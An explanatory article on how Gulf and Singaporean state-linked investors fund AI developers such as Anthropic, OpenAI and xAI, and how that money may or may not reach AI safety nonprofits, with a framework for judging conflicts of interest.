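# Sovereign and Gulf state funding of AI safety and AI research institutions, and conflicts of interest

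## State investors, AI safety institutions and what counts as a conflict of interest

Companies, nonprofits, universities and public bodies carry out AI safety research, which studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. States supply part of the money. A ministry may give a grant, or a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, may buy shares in an AI developer that employs a safety team. States also found universities, pay for conferences and sign research agreements with institutions abroad. The most active state investors in AI are from Singapore and the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Oman have all invested in American AI developers.

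A researcher who studies whether an AI system is dangerous may depend on money from someone who profits from its sales. How serious this conflict of interest is depends on who pays, what they want, how the money reaches the researcher and what the researcher has to judge.

### The investors

Ten bodies recur in accounts of state money in AI. Some are sovereign wealth funds in the strict sense, and others are companies that a state or its rulers own or direct in their official role. The term "state-linked investor" covers both. The roles below follow IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026), a Spanish study; Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*; and SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Beirut.

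| Investor | Owner | Chair | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Founding partners Mubadala and G42; outside investors in its first fund | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, UAE national security adviser | Shares in AI developers and data centres |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, UAE vice-president | General investor with large AI holdings |
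| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Private company; Mubadala and Microsoft hold shares | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan | AI systems, cloud services, data centres |
| Public Investment Fund, PIF (Saudi Arabia) | Saudi state | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Main financier of the national AI plan |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | PIF (majority), Aramco (minority) | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Data centres, an Arabic language model, shares in AI developers |
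| NEOM (Saudi Arabia) | PIF | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Planned city; investor in self-driving cars |
| Qatar Investment Authority, QIA | State of Qatar | Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed Al Thani, central bank governor | Shares in AI developers; backer of Qai, the national AI company |
| Oman Investment Authority, OIA | State of Oman | Sultan Al Habsi, finance minister | Early shareholder in the developer xAI |
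| GIC (Singapore) | Government of Singapore | Lee Hsien Loong, former prime minister | Shares in AI developers and data centres |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Government of Singapore | Teo Chee Hean, former deputy prime minister | Shares in software, chip and quantum-computing firms |

*Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, WAM, confirms that Tahnoon was chair of MGX as of October 2026. SMEX names the chair of G42. The other chairs held office at the end of 2025.

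Ownership is more complicated than a table suggests. MGX closed its first fund at $49 billion, and Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reported that it drew interest from institutions and private investors in North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf. Some of the money MGX spends is therefore not Abu Dhabi's. Humain's ownership has also changed. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, agreed terms for a minority stake in October 2025, and Blake (2026), in *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*, put that stake at 49% from 1 November 2026. The figure comes from a small trade site and deserves some caution.

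In Abu Dhabi, some of the investors are also policymakers. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops and carries out AI policy there, according to the newspaper Aletihad. The council created MGX in March 2024. Khaldoon Al Mubarak is chief executive of Mubadala, vice-chairman of MGX and a member of G42's board. He also chairs the government agency that gives strategic policy advice to the UAE's president, according to the Milken Institute's *Khaldoon Al Mubarak*. These overlapping posts are good evidence that the three investors can act together and in line with state policy, but they are not evidence that any of them has tried to influence a safety researcher.

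### Why they pay for AI

Profit is the most obvious motive. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, cites an MGX spokesperson who valued the firm's unrealised gain on one AI developer, Anthropic, at about $20 billion in November 2026. Earlier investments did less well. Almost a decade ago, financial analysts criticised the Gulf funds for investing heavily in speculative technology companies, and Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, considers some of that criticism fair. PIF and Mubadala put large sums into the Japanese company SoftBank's first Vision Fund, launched in 2017. The fund backed WeWork, which later filed for bankruptcy.

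Profit is only one influence on where the money goes. IE University found that 11 of the 20 deals PIF closed in the 18 months to December 2025 were for projects or joint ventures in Saudi Arabia. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, describes AI as a hedge for states that expect oil to bring them less revenue and influence in the coming decades. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to supply 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade and that the UAE wants 40% by 2031.

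An AI industry of that size needs advanced chips, and the United States restricts their export. Under President Biden, those restrictions covered the Gulf to help keep the chips from China. President Trump's visit in May 2025 brought agreements on chip sales and data centres, and a year later the UAE received its first Nvidia chips for a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Soliman argues that shareholdings also help Gulf states by giving them early sight of new technology and opening the way to collaboration. Mubadala's dealings with Together AI, a San Francisco cloud company, fit that argument. Mubadala invested $100 million in the company in July 2026, and by September the company had agreed to open an office in Abu Dhabi, according to WAM's *Mubadala, Together AI partner to explore AI infrastructure opportunities in UAE* (2026).

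Reputation abroad is also part of the return on Gulf states' AI investments, according to two sources that disagree about the investments' merits. A white paper from the UAE Embassy (2024) presents the move from oil to data and computing power as a way to make the country a global force in technology. SMEX describes the same investments more critically, as a way for governments that have used imported spyware against journalists and dissidents to gain soft power.

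Each motive gives the funder a different interest in safety research. A shareholder in an AI developer gains when the developer releases models quickly and loses when a safety finding delays a release. A state that needs American chips gains when experts conclude that exports to the Gulf are safe. A state that seeks standing, though, may hardly care what the research concludes, because it benefits from its association with respected researchers even when their findings are unwelcome.

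### How much money

IE University's researchers produced their study with ICEX, Spain's trade and investment agency, so a state body also helped produce the main count of state investment. They recorded 391 direct investments by sovereign wealth funds between July 2024 and December 2025, in deals worth $404 billion. In the previous 18 months the funds had made more investments, 473, but in much smaller deals, worth $211 billion in total.

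AI, data centres and semiconductors accounted for 30 of the 359 separate deals but $118.5 billion, or 29%, of the total value. About $56 billion of this was in companies that develop large models or sell AI and data software, as Databricks does, and $43 billion was in data centres and related infrastructure. QIA took part in nine of the 30 deals, MGX in seven, GIC and Temasek in six each and Mubadala in five.

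The sums overstate what the states paid. In most cases the researchers record the value of the whole deal rather than the fund's share. When GIC and QIA joined a $13 billion financing of Anthropic in September 2025, the researchers counted all $13 billion, including private investors' money. In ranking individual funds, they also credit each participant with the full deal, so the funds' totals add up to about $496 billion, well above the deals' combined value of $404 billion. Correcting this from outside is nearly impossible because the funds rarely disclose their own payments. Of the 23 deals with two or more sovereign investors, only one, the purchase of a stake in a German electricity grid, has public figures for each fund's contribution.

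Global SWF, a research firm that tracks state investors, put sovereign wealth funds' 2025 investment in AI and digitalisation at $66 billion, with Mubadala investing the most at $12.9 billion, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. This figure covers a different period and category from IE University's, so the two are not directly comparable. State investors from the Middle East and North Africa kept investing during a regional war, putting $102 billion into 245 deals in the first nine months of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Global sovereign wealth funds invest $29.4 billion in 114 deals* (2026). Nearly 30% of that money went to technology, including AI, according to Eurasia Review's *The Gulf’s Two-Track Strategy*.

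These figures measure the wealth and reach of the funders but do not separate out safety research. It is much harder to determine how much money reaches a safety team or a research nonprofit.

### Who receives it

The large AI developers fund their safety teams from revenue and investors' money. Varghese reports that when MGX joined a $65 billion financing of Anthropic in 2026, it said the money would expand computing capacity and support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers). MGX did not say how much would go to safety and interpretability research.

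Nonprofits test models or work on unsolved technical problems, and they rely mainly on grants and donations, so one funder can matter a great deal to them. Universities have more sources of income, except where a state founded the institution, as Abu Dhabi did with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Think tanks mostly advise on policy. Questions such as chip exports leave them much room for judgement, and some of the governments with the most at stake also fund research. Public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, depend on a government that may want both safe AI and a thriving domestic AI industry, the same mix of aims for which critics fault the Gulf states.

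### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, wrote that a conflict exists where a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The US Institute of Medicine adapted this in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) to cover circumstances that create a risk of such influence. Under the 2009 definition, nobody has to show that judgement was affected, or even that it usually is in such circumstances.

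The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve. For a doctor it is the patient's health, and for someone who tests AI models it is an accurate account of what a model can do. Secondary interests include money, promotion, fame and loyalty to friends, and most are legitimate. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on money largely because outsiders can count it.

Suppose a nonprofit tests AI models before their release. A sovereign wealth fund provides half its budget and also owns shares in the company whose model is being tested. The testers conclude that the model is dangerous and publish the result in full. They handled their conflict of interest well, but they had one from the moment they took on the test, because they were relying on the fund to renew its grant.

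Suppose a philosopher with a permanent university post and no outside income admires the UAE's development plans and writes that Washington should sell it more chips. She may be biased, but she has no financial conflict of interest, because nobody with a stake in the question pays her. If an Emirati ministry later pays for her trip to a conference and she keeps writing about chip exports, she has a small conflict.

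"Small" has a fairly precise sense here, because Thompson judged the severity of a conflict by how likely the influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the professional has wide discretion. The harm is greater when the judgement affects many people and nobody else can check it. Nearly every paid researcher falls under the definition, but to very different degrees, which answers the complaint that it is too broad. By the same test, a company safety researcher whose pay includes shares in that company has a larger secondary interest than the philosopher with her air ticket.

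Other terms describe different things, and the nonprofit's case can separate them:

- Bias is a consistent lean in the results, whatever its cause. It would be present if the nonprofit's tests regularly came out kinder to the fund's companies than the evidence warranted.
- Corruption is the abuse of a position for gain, for instance if the director deleted a finding in return for a new grant.
- Foreign agency turns on direction. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, the central question is whether someone carries out political or similar work at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal. A director who lobbied Congress because the fund asked would probably qualify. A director who merely accepted its grant would not.

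### How directly the money arrives

State money reaches safety researchers by five main routes, which run here from the most direct to the least.

1. State grant. A ministry or state fund pays the institution itself, often through a restricted grant, which the recipient may spend only on a purpose agreed with the funder.
2. Joint programme. A state body and an institution share research topics, staff or computing power, sometimes with no cash at all. In October 2026 G42 and MBZUAI signed separate memoranda with AMI Labs, a Paris company that the AI scientist Yann LeCun founded. EnterpriseAM's *More UAE-France cooperation, M42, Adia, Hotpack lock in overseas* (2026) lists cloud infrastructure and AI models under G42's memorandum and research under the university's, and gives no value for either.
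3. Company shares. A state-linked investor buys into a developer, whose managers then decide how much reaches the safety team. If the investor buys from an existing shareholder, the developer itself receives nothing.
4. Donations from people whom those shares enriched. State demand can help to raise a company's share price, and founders or employees may then give part of their wealth to research nonprofits. The state does not choose the recipients and may not know who they are.
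5. Events. A state pays for the hall, the flights or the stage. Researchers get hospitality and an audience, while their research budgets may get nothing.

Funding research more directly does not necessarily give a state more influence over it. A government can give a grant and never ask about it again, while a chief executive may listen closely to a large shareholder. Events come last because so little of the money pays for research, even though the state may pay for a researcher's flight directly.

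The routes also require different evidence. A grant agreement names the payer and the recipient, and a financing announcement usually names the investors. Tracing a company founder's donation back to state money requires showing that the state money raised the value of the shares, that the donor drew on that gain, and that the gift reached the institution. Each step needs its own evidence, and a conclusion that skips one is an inference, even if it is plausible.

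## State-linked shareholders in companies that do AI safety research

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is an unusually clear case of a developer with a safety mission that has taken Gulf money, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put his reasons in writing. He and other former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021 out of concern about OpenAI's approach to safety. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 and decided in 2025 to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. By the time it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore had bought shares.

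### The FTX stake and the refusal of Saudi money

Emirati state money entered Anthropic through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested in 2021 and whose estate still held roughly 8% of the company. In March 2024 CNBC reported, citing people familiar with the sale of the stake, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. The founders could object to proposed buyers but did not plan to object to Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign wealth fund.

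The largest buyer of FTX's stake in Anthropic was ATIC Third International Investment, a UAE company tied to Mubadala, which agreed to pay just under $500 million. At the $18.4 billion valuation used in the sale, that bought about 2.7% of Anthropic. The FTX estate sold about two-thirds of its stake for $884 million and the rest a few months later for about $452 million. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, incorrectly gives $884 million as the price of the whole stake.

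The money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic, and the shares carried no voting rights. Anthropic turned away one Gulf monarchy on security grounds while another bought the largest block, so the company had no general rule against state or authoritarian investors.

### Amodei's argument for taking the money

In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired obtained and quoted at length, Amodei said that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. His argument for doing so had four main premises, each open to challenge.

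Amodei's first argument was about capital. He put the money available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wrote that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to remain among the companies with the most capable models. This argument rests on Anthropic's founding belief that a safety-minded developer does more good with leading models, because it can study the most powerful systems and influence its rivals. Anyone who rejects that belief has little reason to accept the rest of the memo.

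Anthropic's later accounts suggest that it needed Gulf capital less than Amodei expected. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's listing documents that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025. Revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of that year to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The unspent cash is also useful because it reassures the suppliers with whom Anthropic has signed very large contracts for computing power. The Gulf money probably helped, but Anthropic could probably have replaced it because so many private investors joined the same rounds.

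Amodei's next premise was that the stakes would be purely financial, so investors would share in the profits but not get anything else, such as a promise to build data centres in their countries. He admitted that this would be hard to sustain. The prospect of money in later rounds would give the investors some soft power, he wrote, and the largest sums might not be available without concessions. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without making any and to hold firm if investors asked for more, which depends on managers refusing when they have the most to lose by it.

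Amodei then argued that letting a country host data centres was more dangerous than selling it shares. A host country has the chips on its territory and controls the electricity, so it could seize the equipment, cut off the power or try to copy a model, while a shareholder has only a claim on profits. He feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for military dominance or to pressure democracies. Anthropic had argued for keeping large data centres out of the Gulf but had lost, and its rivals were now planning to build there.

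However, profits can pay for data centres. MGX's unrealised gain on Anthropic is about $20 billion, two-thirds of the roughly $30 billion that Hancock gives as the cost of the AI campus G42 is developing in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. Amodei could fairly reply that Abu Dhabi was never short of money and that American export licences limit its purchases of advanced chips more than cash does, but that reply would no longer hold if the limits were lifted.

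Amodei also expected people to call Anthropic hypocritical. He wrote that a company can consistently support a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what everyone else does. Similarly, a power company can campaign for a carbon tax and keep burning gas until there is one. This reasoning is strongest when one company's restraint would hurt it a lot and change little. Restraint by Anthropic alone would have changed little, because MGX also bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. But the same reasoning would allow Anthropic to build data centres in the Gulf once its rivals had done so, unless one accepts the claim that hosting them there is far more dangerous than taking Gulf investment.

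In the memo, Amodei accepted that the investments would probably enrich dictators and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The first Gulf investment after the memo came within two months. State-linked investors took part in Anthropic's last three funding rounds before its listing and in the listing itself.

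| Financing | Date | Amount | Valuation afterwards | State-linked investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | GIC, QIA |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek |
| Stock-market listing | November 2026 | About $107 billion | About $1.5 trillion | MGX |

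The evidence is strongest for Singapore. GIC (2026) announced that it had led Series G with Coatue, an American investment firm, after a significant investment in Series F. A later release from GIC (2026) lists GIC as a co-lead of Series H and MGX and Temasek among the significant investors. QIA is not on that list. The table includes it because Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service, reported that QIA had joined all three rounds.

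In *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, Fitzgerald (2026) reports MGX's role in Series G and its purchase of more shares at the listing. Fitzgerald also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another of the emirate's funds, as a backer. The article appeared in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper owned by a media group that belongs to Sheikh Mansour, Mubadala's chair. The newspaper is well placed to know what MGX bought, but less likely to criticise the purchase.

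Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its listing. Existing shareholders sold just under 24 million of these, and a report by the American public broadcaster WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), identifies the sellers as the seven founders. Anthropic also raised $26 billion by selling shares privately to technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which brought its total proceeds to about $105 billion before fees.

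Each private round sold only 7% to 8% of Anthropic, split among many investors, so every state fund's holding is small. GIC is the only state fund whose total investment is public. *'IPO and beyond'*, an article by Chong in Singapore's Straits Times that cites Bloomberg, reports that GIC invested more than $4.5 billion over the three rounds and that its shares were worth about $15 billion at the listing price. That is about 1% of the company. MGX's holding must be worth more than its $20 billion gain, so it probably exceeds 1%. By comparison, Amazon and Google each hold shares worth more than $100 billion.

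### The charge of a double standard

In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Its main example was China, where it said the Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and strengthen the army.

In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026), a reporter at the American news site The Intercept, objected that Anthropic's paper did not mention Abu Dhabi, which owned part of the company. He described Abu Dhabi as a repressive dictatorship and said Anthropic seldom acknowledged the emirate's stake in public. He also rejected the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI, writing that the US government already uses the same kinds of tools for intelligence, war and the repression of minorities.

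He alleges both inconsistency and omission. Amodei had prepared an answer to the charge of inconsistency a year earlier. The policy paper is about who should lead in developing and deploying AI, and a holding of 1% or 2% does not give Abu Dhabi control of Anthropic's models. Someone can accept that answer and still think a company that advises the public about authoritarian governments should mention that one of them is a shareholder. Anthropic's financing announcements had named the state funds, but few readers of a policy paper would have looked there.

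It is much harder to judge whether the shareholding affected what the paper said. The choice of subject is weak evidence either way. A paper written to please Gulf investors might well concentrate on China and say little about Gulf monarchies, but so might a paper by a company with no Gulf investors, because China is America's main competitor in AI.

### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has closer ties to Abu Dhabi than Anthropic does. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion financing in 2026, according to Fitzgerald, and was already an original backer of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI and four other technology companies. The planned size is one gigawatt, within a campus that could reach five, according to Hancock, who reported in June 2026 that the first 200 megawatts should be running by the end of the year. Sheikh Tahnoon thus chairs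 both MGX, a large shareholder in OpenAI, and G42, which will host some of OpenAI's computing, a combination Amodei hoped to avoid.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has taken money from more Gulf investors than either of its rivals. QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company, joined its Series C round in December 2024. Humain then put $3 billion into a $20 billion round in early 2026, in which MGX also took part. Humain's share of that round was 15%, and it described itself as a significant minority shareholder. Soon afterwards xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and Humain's holding became a much smaller percentage of a much larger company. The two companies also have a data-centre agreement. In November 2025 they announced plans to develop more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity together in Saudi Arabia.

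MGX has invested in all three developers. If Anthropic delayed a model and customers moved to OpenAI, MGX would recover part of its loss through its OpenAI shares, while an investor in Anthropic alone would not. MGX would lose more from a finding that led governments to restrict the whole industry, because that would reduce the value of all its holdings at once. A fund in this position could therefore be much less concerned about safety tests of a single model than about research that supports strict regulation.

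### What a small shareholder can do

Shareholders usually influence a company by voting, but Anthropic has severely limited that route. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of seven directors according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

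Ordinary voting shares carry the other 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A fund with 1% of those shares would have about half a percent of that vote and no say over the trust's directors. Even if every state fund voted the same way, the founders could outvote them.

This arrangement protects the company from outside shareholders better than it protects safety work from the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders have the most control over Anthropic and also a great deal of money at stake. The National's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026) values each founder's holding at about $20 billion at the listing price.

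Large investors in private companies often negotiate for a board seat, the right to appoint a board observer, or regular financial reports. A director helps choose the chief executive and sees confidential plans, while an observer can attend board meetings but not vote. Even a very large holding does not guarantee a director or an observer. Allocations, a firm that sells services to private investors, cites court disclosures from early 2025 showing that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic but had no voting control, board seat or observer.

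American law gives foreign funds a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Since 2018, it has had power over even small stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology. A fund that wants only profit can avoid much of this scrutiny by giving up those rights. The law supports Amodei's idea of a purely financial stake, but it does little about informal contact between a fund and a company's managers.

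The prospect of more money is the kind of influence that worried Amodei, and simple arithmetic shows why it can exceed a fund's voting power. Suppose a fund invested $1 billion in Series H, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion:

- Its share of the company would be $1 billion ÷ $965 billion, or about 0.1%.
- Its share of the round would be $1 billion ÷ $65 billion, or about 1.5%.
- Companies had already committed $15 billion of the round, so its share of the new money would be $1 billion ÷ $50 billion, or 2%.

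A $10 billion investment would give the fund only 1% of Anthropic, less than any one of the founders owns, but would supply a fifth of the new money. If Anthropic's managers expected to raise a similar sum a year later, they would have good reason to keep the fund happy, however many votes it had.

How much this matters depends on whether the companies could raise money elsewhere. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion under its contracts within 12 months, The Tech Portal reports. Its listing then raised another $105 billion, giving it more than three times what it needed for that year's commitments. But its total commitments came to $895.4 billion, most of it for computing. Anthropic will have to pay for much of that from revenue and may well need to raise more money. As a listed company it can now sell new shares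 to thousands of investors, which makes any single fund easier to replace. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, so until then it must rely on a smaller group of private investors.

Google's investment in Anthropic is the clearest documented case of an investor attaching conditions to later funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Augment reports that Amazon's commitment of up to $33 billion to Anthropic also includes payments that depend on milestones. A revenue target gives managers a reason to release a model on time even when the safety team wants longer to test it. Funding announcements rarely mention such terms, so their absence from a sovereign wealth fund's press release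 is weak evidence that the deal has none.

Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, said that besides investing in Anthropic, GIC had helped it with computing infrastructure, introduced its managers to business leaders and supported its expansion abroad, according to Chong. GIC has also invested in Ode, a company that helps businesses use Anthropic's models. These ties don't give GIC a vote, but they make the relationship longer and closer, which makes influence more likely according to Dennis Thompson's test.

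Investors have the most leverage over a company when they host its data centres, because the company can find a new shareholder more quickly than a new data centre. Anthropic's state investors could not threaten a quick sale after the listing. The Tech Portal reports that holders of more than 0.5% may have to wait up to a year before selling some or all of their shares. GIC is above that threshold, and MGX probably is too. By contrast, in a dispute with OpenAI, G42 could delay construction or withhold capacity that OpenAI had planned to use.

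### Effects on safety research

A state investor could weaken a company's safety research without ever mentioning it. Managers might expect the fund to dislike a delay and shorten a test on their own initiative. To document such an effect, an investigator would need something like an internal message, a cancelled project or testimony from a researcher who saw it happen. Records of payments and shareholdings do not provide that evidence. Amodei's memo comes closest, because it shows that a chief executive took the danger of soft power seriously, but he wrote it before the Gulf rounds and was describing a risk rather than an observed effect. Any claim that state investment has affected safety work at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI is therefore an inference from the investors' interests.

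There is somewhat better evidence that shareholders in general affect how Anthropic talks about safety. Mowshowitz found that its listing documents only briefly mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future. In his view, they also played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety and made clear that it would not slow its development of new models on its own. Lawyers write such documents cautiously, and the company may behave better than its prospectus suggests. If the change in tone does reflect investor pressure, that pressure comes from all investors, and the state funds are a small part of them.

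Employees have a more immediate stake than any Gulf fund because they carry out the safety tests themselves, while a state fund can affect a result only through managers. The National cites an estimate from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, that about 5,100 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held stock worth more than $1 million on the day of the listing. If that is right, nearly everyone who tests the company's models for danger stands to lose money when a test delays a release. Some of them may later give part of this wealth to research nonprofits.

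Shareholders can also benefit from safety research, because a serious accident could destroy much of a company's value and a reputation for care attracts customers. Emanuel said that Anthropic's emphasis on responsible development had strengthened GIC's confidence in the company. Safety research was one of several stated uses of the Series H money, so the round may have added a lot to the safety budget or almost nothing.

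### Royal and private money from the Gulf

Some Gulf investors in these companies are private. One is Damac Properties, a UAE property company that invested early in Anthropic. Its investment is not evidence of state influence over AI research. Damac's founder, Hussain Sajwani, told a conference in Dubai that he had made as much from Anthropic in under two years as in 30 years of business.

Companies linked to ruling families are harder to classify. Hancock reports that International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, invested in SpaceX in 2022. IHC's shares trade publicly, but Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it and his family's private business owns most of it. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which of IHC's decisions are commercial and which serve the state. Kingdom Holding, the early investor in xAI, belongs mainly to the Saudi prince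 Alwaleed bin Talal. PIF has owned about 17% of Kingdom Holding since 2022, which gives the Saudi state a share of the profits but not control.

Alwaleed's son, Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed, has invested in Umanitek, a Swiss firm that develops AI tools to counter harmful content online. Khaled runs a private venture capital firm, and his royal title alone does not make the investment state funding, because it does not show that the Saudi state supplied the money or chose the company.

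Private royal wealth in Saudi Arabia is not fully independent of the state. The government detained Alwaleed in 2017, along with other princes and businessmen, and released him after a settlement whose terms remain secret. A critic could reasonably argue that his son Khaled would hesitate to back research that embarrassed the crown prince. That argument concerns pressure on a private investor and would need evidence about Khaled's own decisions. It would not show that the Umanitek investment was state money, which would require different evidence, such as a PIF contribution to the fund that made it.

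## State money in nonprofit AI safety research, direct and indirect

Nonprofits do much of the AI safety research that companies do not control. METR and FAR.AI, two of the best known, publish the names of their main supporters, and no Gulf government or sovereign wealth fund is among them. Gulf money could still reach such groups indirectly, because some of their donors own AI company shares that rose in value while state funds were also buying shares.

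### What the nonprofits disclose

METR studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems. It thanks more than a dozen named supporters on its website, including one state body, Britain's AI Security Institute, which also runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. States therefore pay independent safety researchers directly, but the documented payers are European.

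The AI Safety Fund pays for outside research and has raised more than $10 million since October 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The four companies founded the Forum, an industry body. Company donations are the shortest indirect route for state money, since a company with state shareholders can give its own money directly. But if Anthropic contributed at the start, it did so nearly two years before GIC and QIA joined its funding rounds.

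The public record is uneven across the eight organisations below.

| Organisation | Funding on public record | What that record does not show |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Five principal supporters behind more than $30 million in 2025 | Amount from each; smaller supporters |
| METR | Named supporters; about $71 million in commitments over six months to August 2026 | Amounts and dates for each; the donors behind pooled funds |
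| Redwood Research | $36 million from Coefficient Giving, November 2025 | Other funders |
| Center for AI Safety | Grants in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | Other funders |
| Future of Life Institute | A cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum; an early $1 million from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Other donors |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1.95 million from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Other income |
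| LawZero | Backers at its launch in 2025, including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute | Amount from each; later donors |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies, three foundations and Tallinn | Amount from each |

A Gulf fund that was a main supporter of FAR.AI, METR or the AI Safety Fund ought to appear on their lists, so the absence of one is moderately good evidence that they had no such supporter. The other five rows rest on records of individual gifts, which support no conclusion about Gulf money. For example, Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records one grant for general support, which does not show who else funds the association.

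A long list of funders can still leave some donors unidentified. METR's first large institutional funding came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) describes as a collaborative funding initiative. METR also takes money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. In both cases, METR names the pool but not the people who paid into it.

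### FAR.AI's five supporters

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) credits a "diverse group" of funders and argues that diversified funding protects FAR.AI's independence. It names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund, but gives no amounts, which makes it hard to judge how diversified the funding is.

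Coefficient, one of the five funders, seems to have given nearly all the money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies the funder's own record, lists a single three-year grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient in September 2025. If FAR.AI counted the whole grant in its 2025 total, and that total was only slightly above $30 million, Coefficient supplied more than 90% of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant was at most $919,000, including a matching pledge, and Longterm Wiki lists Tallinn as the source.

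Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of American tax filings, lists $31.5 million in grants to FAR.AI between 2022 and 2025. About four-fifths of that came from two managers of donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust ($14.6 million) and Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($10.8 million). A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction when contributing and later recommends where the money should go, but the public filing names the fund's manager instead of the donor. A state-linked donor could use the same arrangement, though there is no sign that any has done so here.

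FAR.AI also makes grants. Its *Grantmaking* page describes a $12 million programme for academics and independent researchers, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) funded. A Berkeley researcher with one of these grants receives money that went from Coefficient's donors to Coefficient, and then through FAR.AI.

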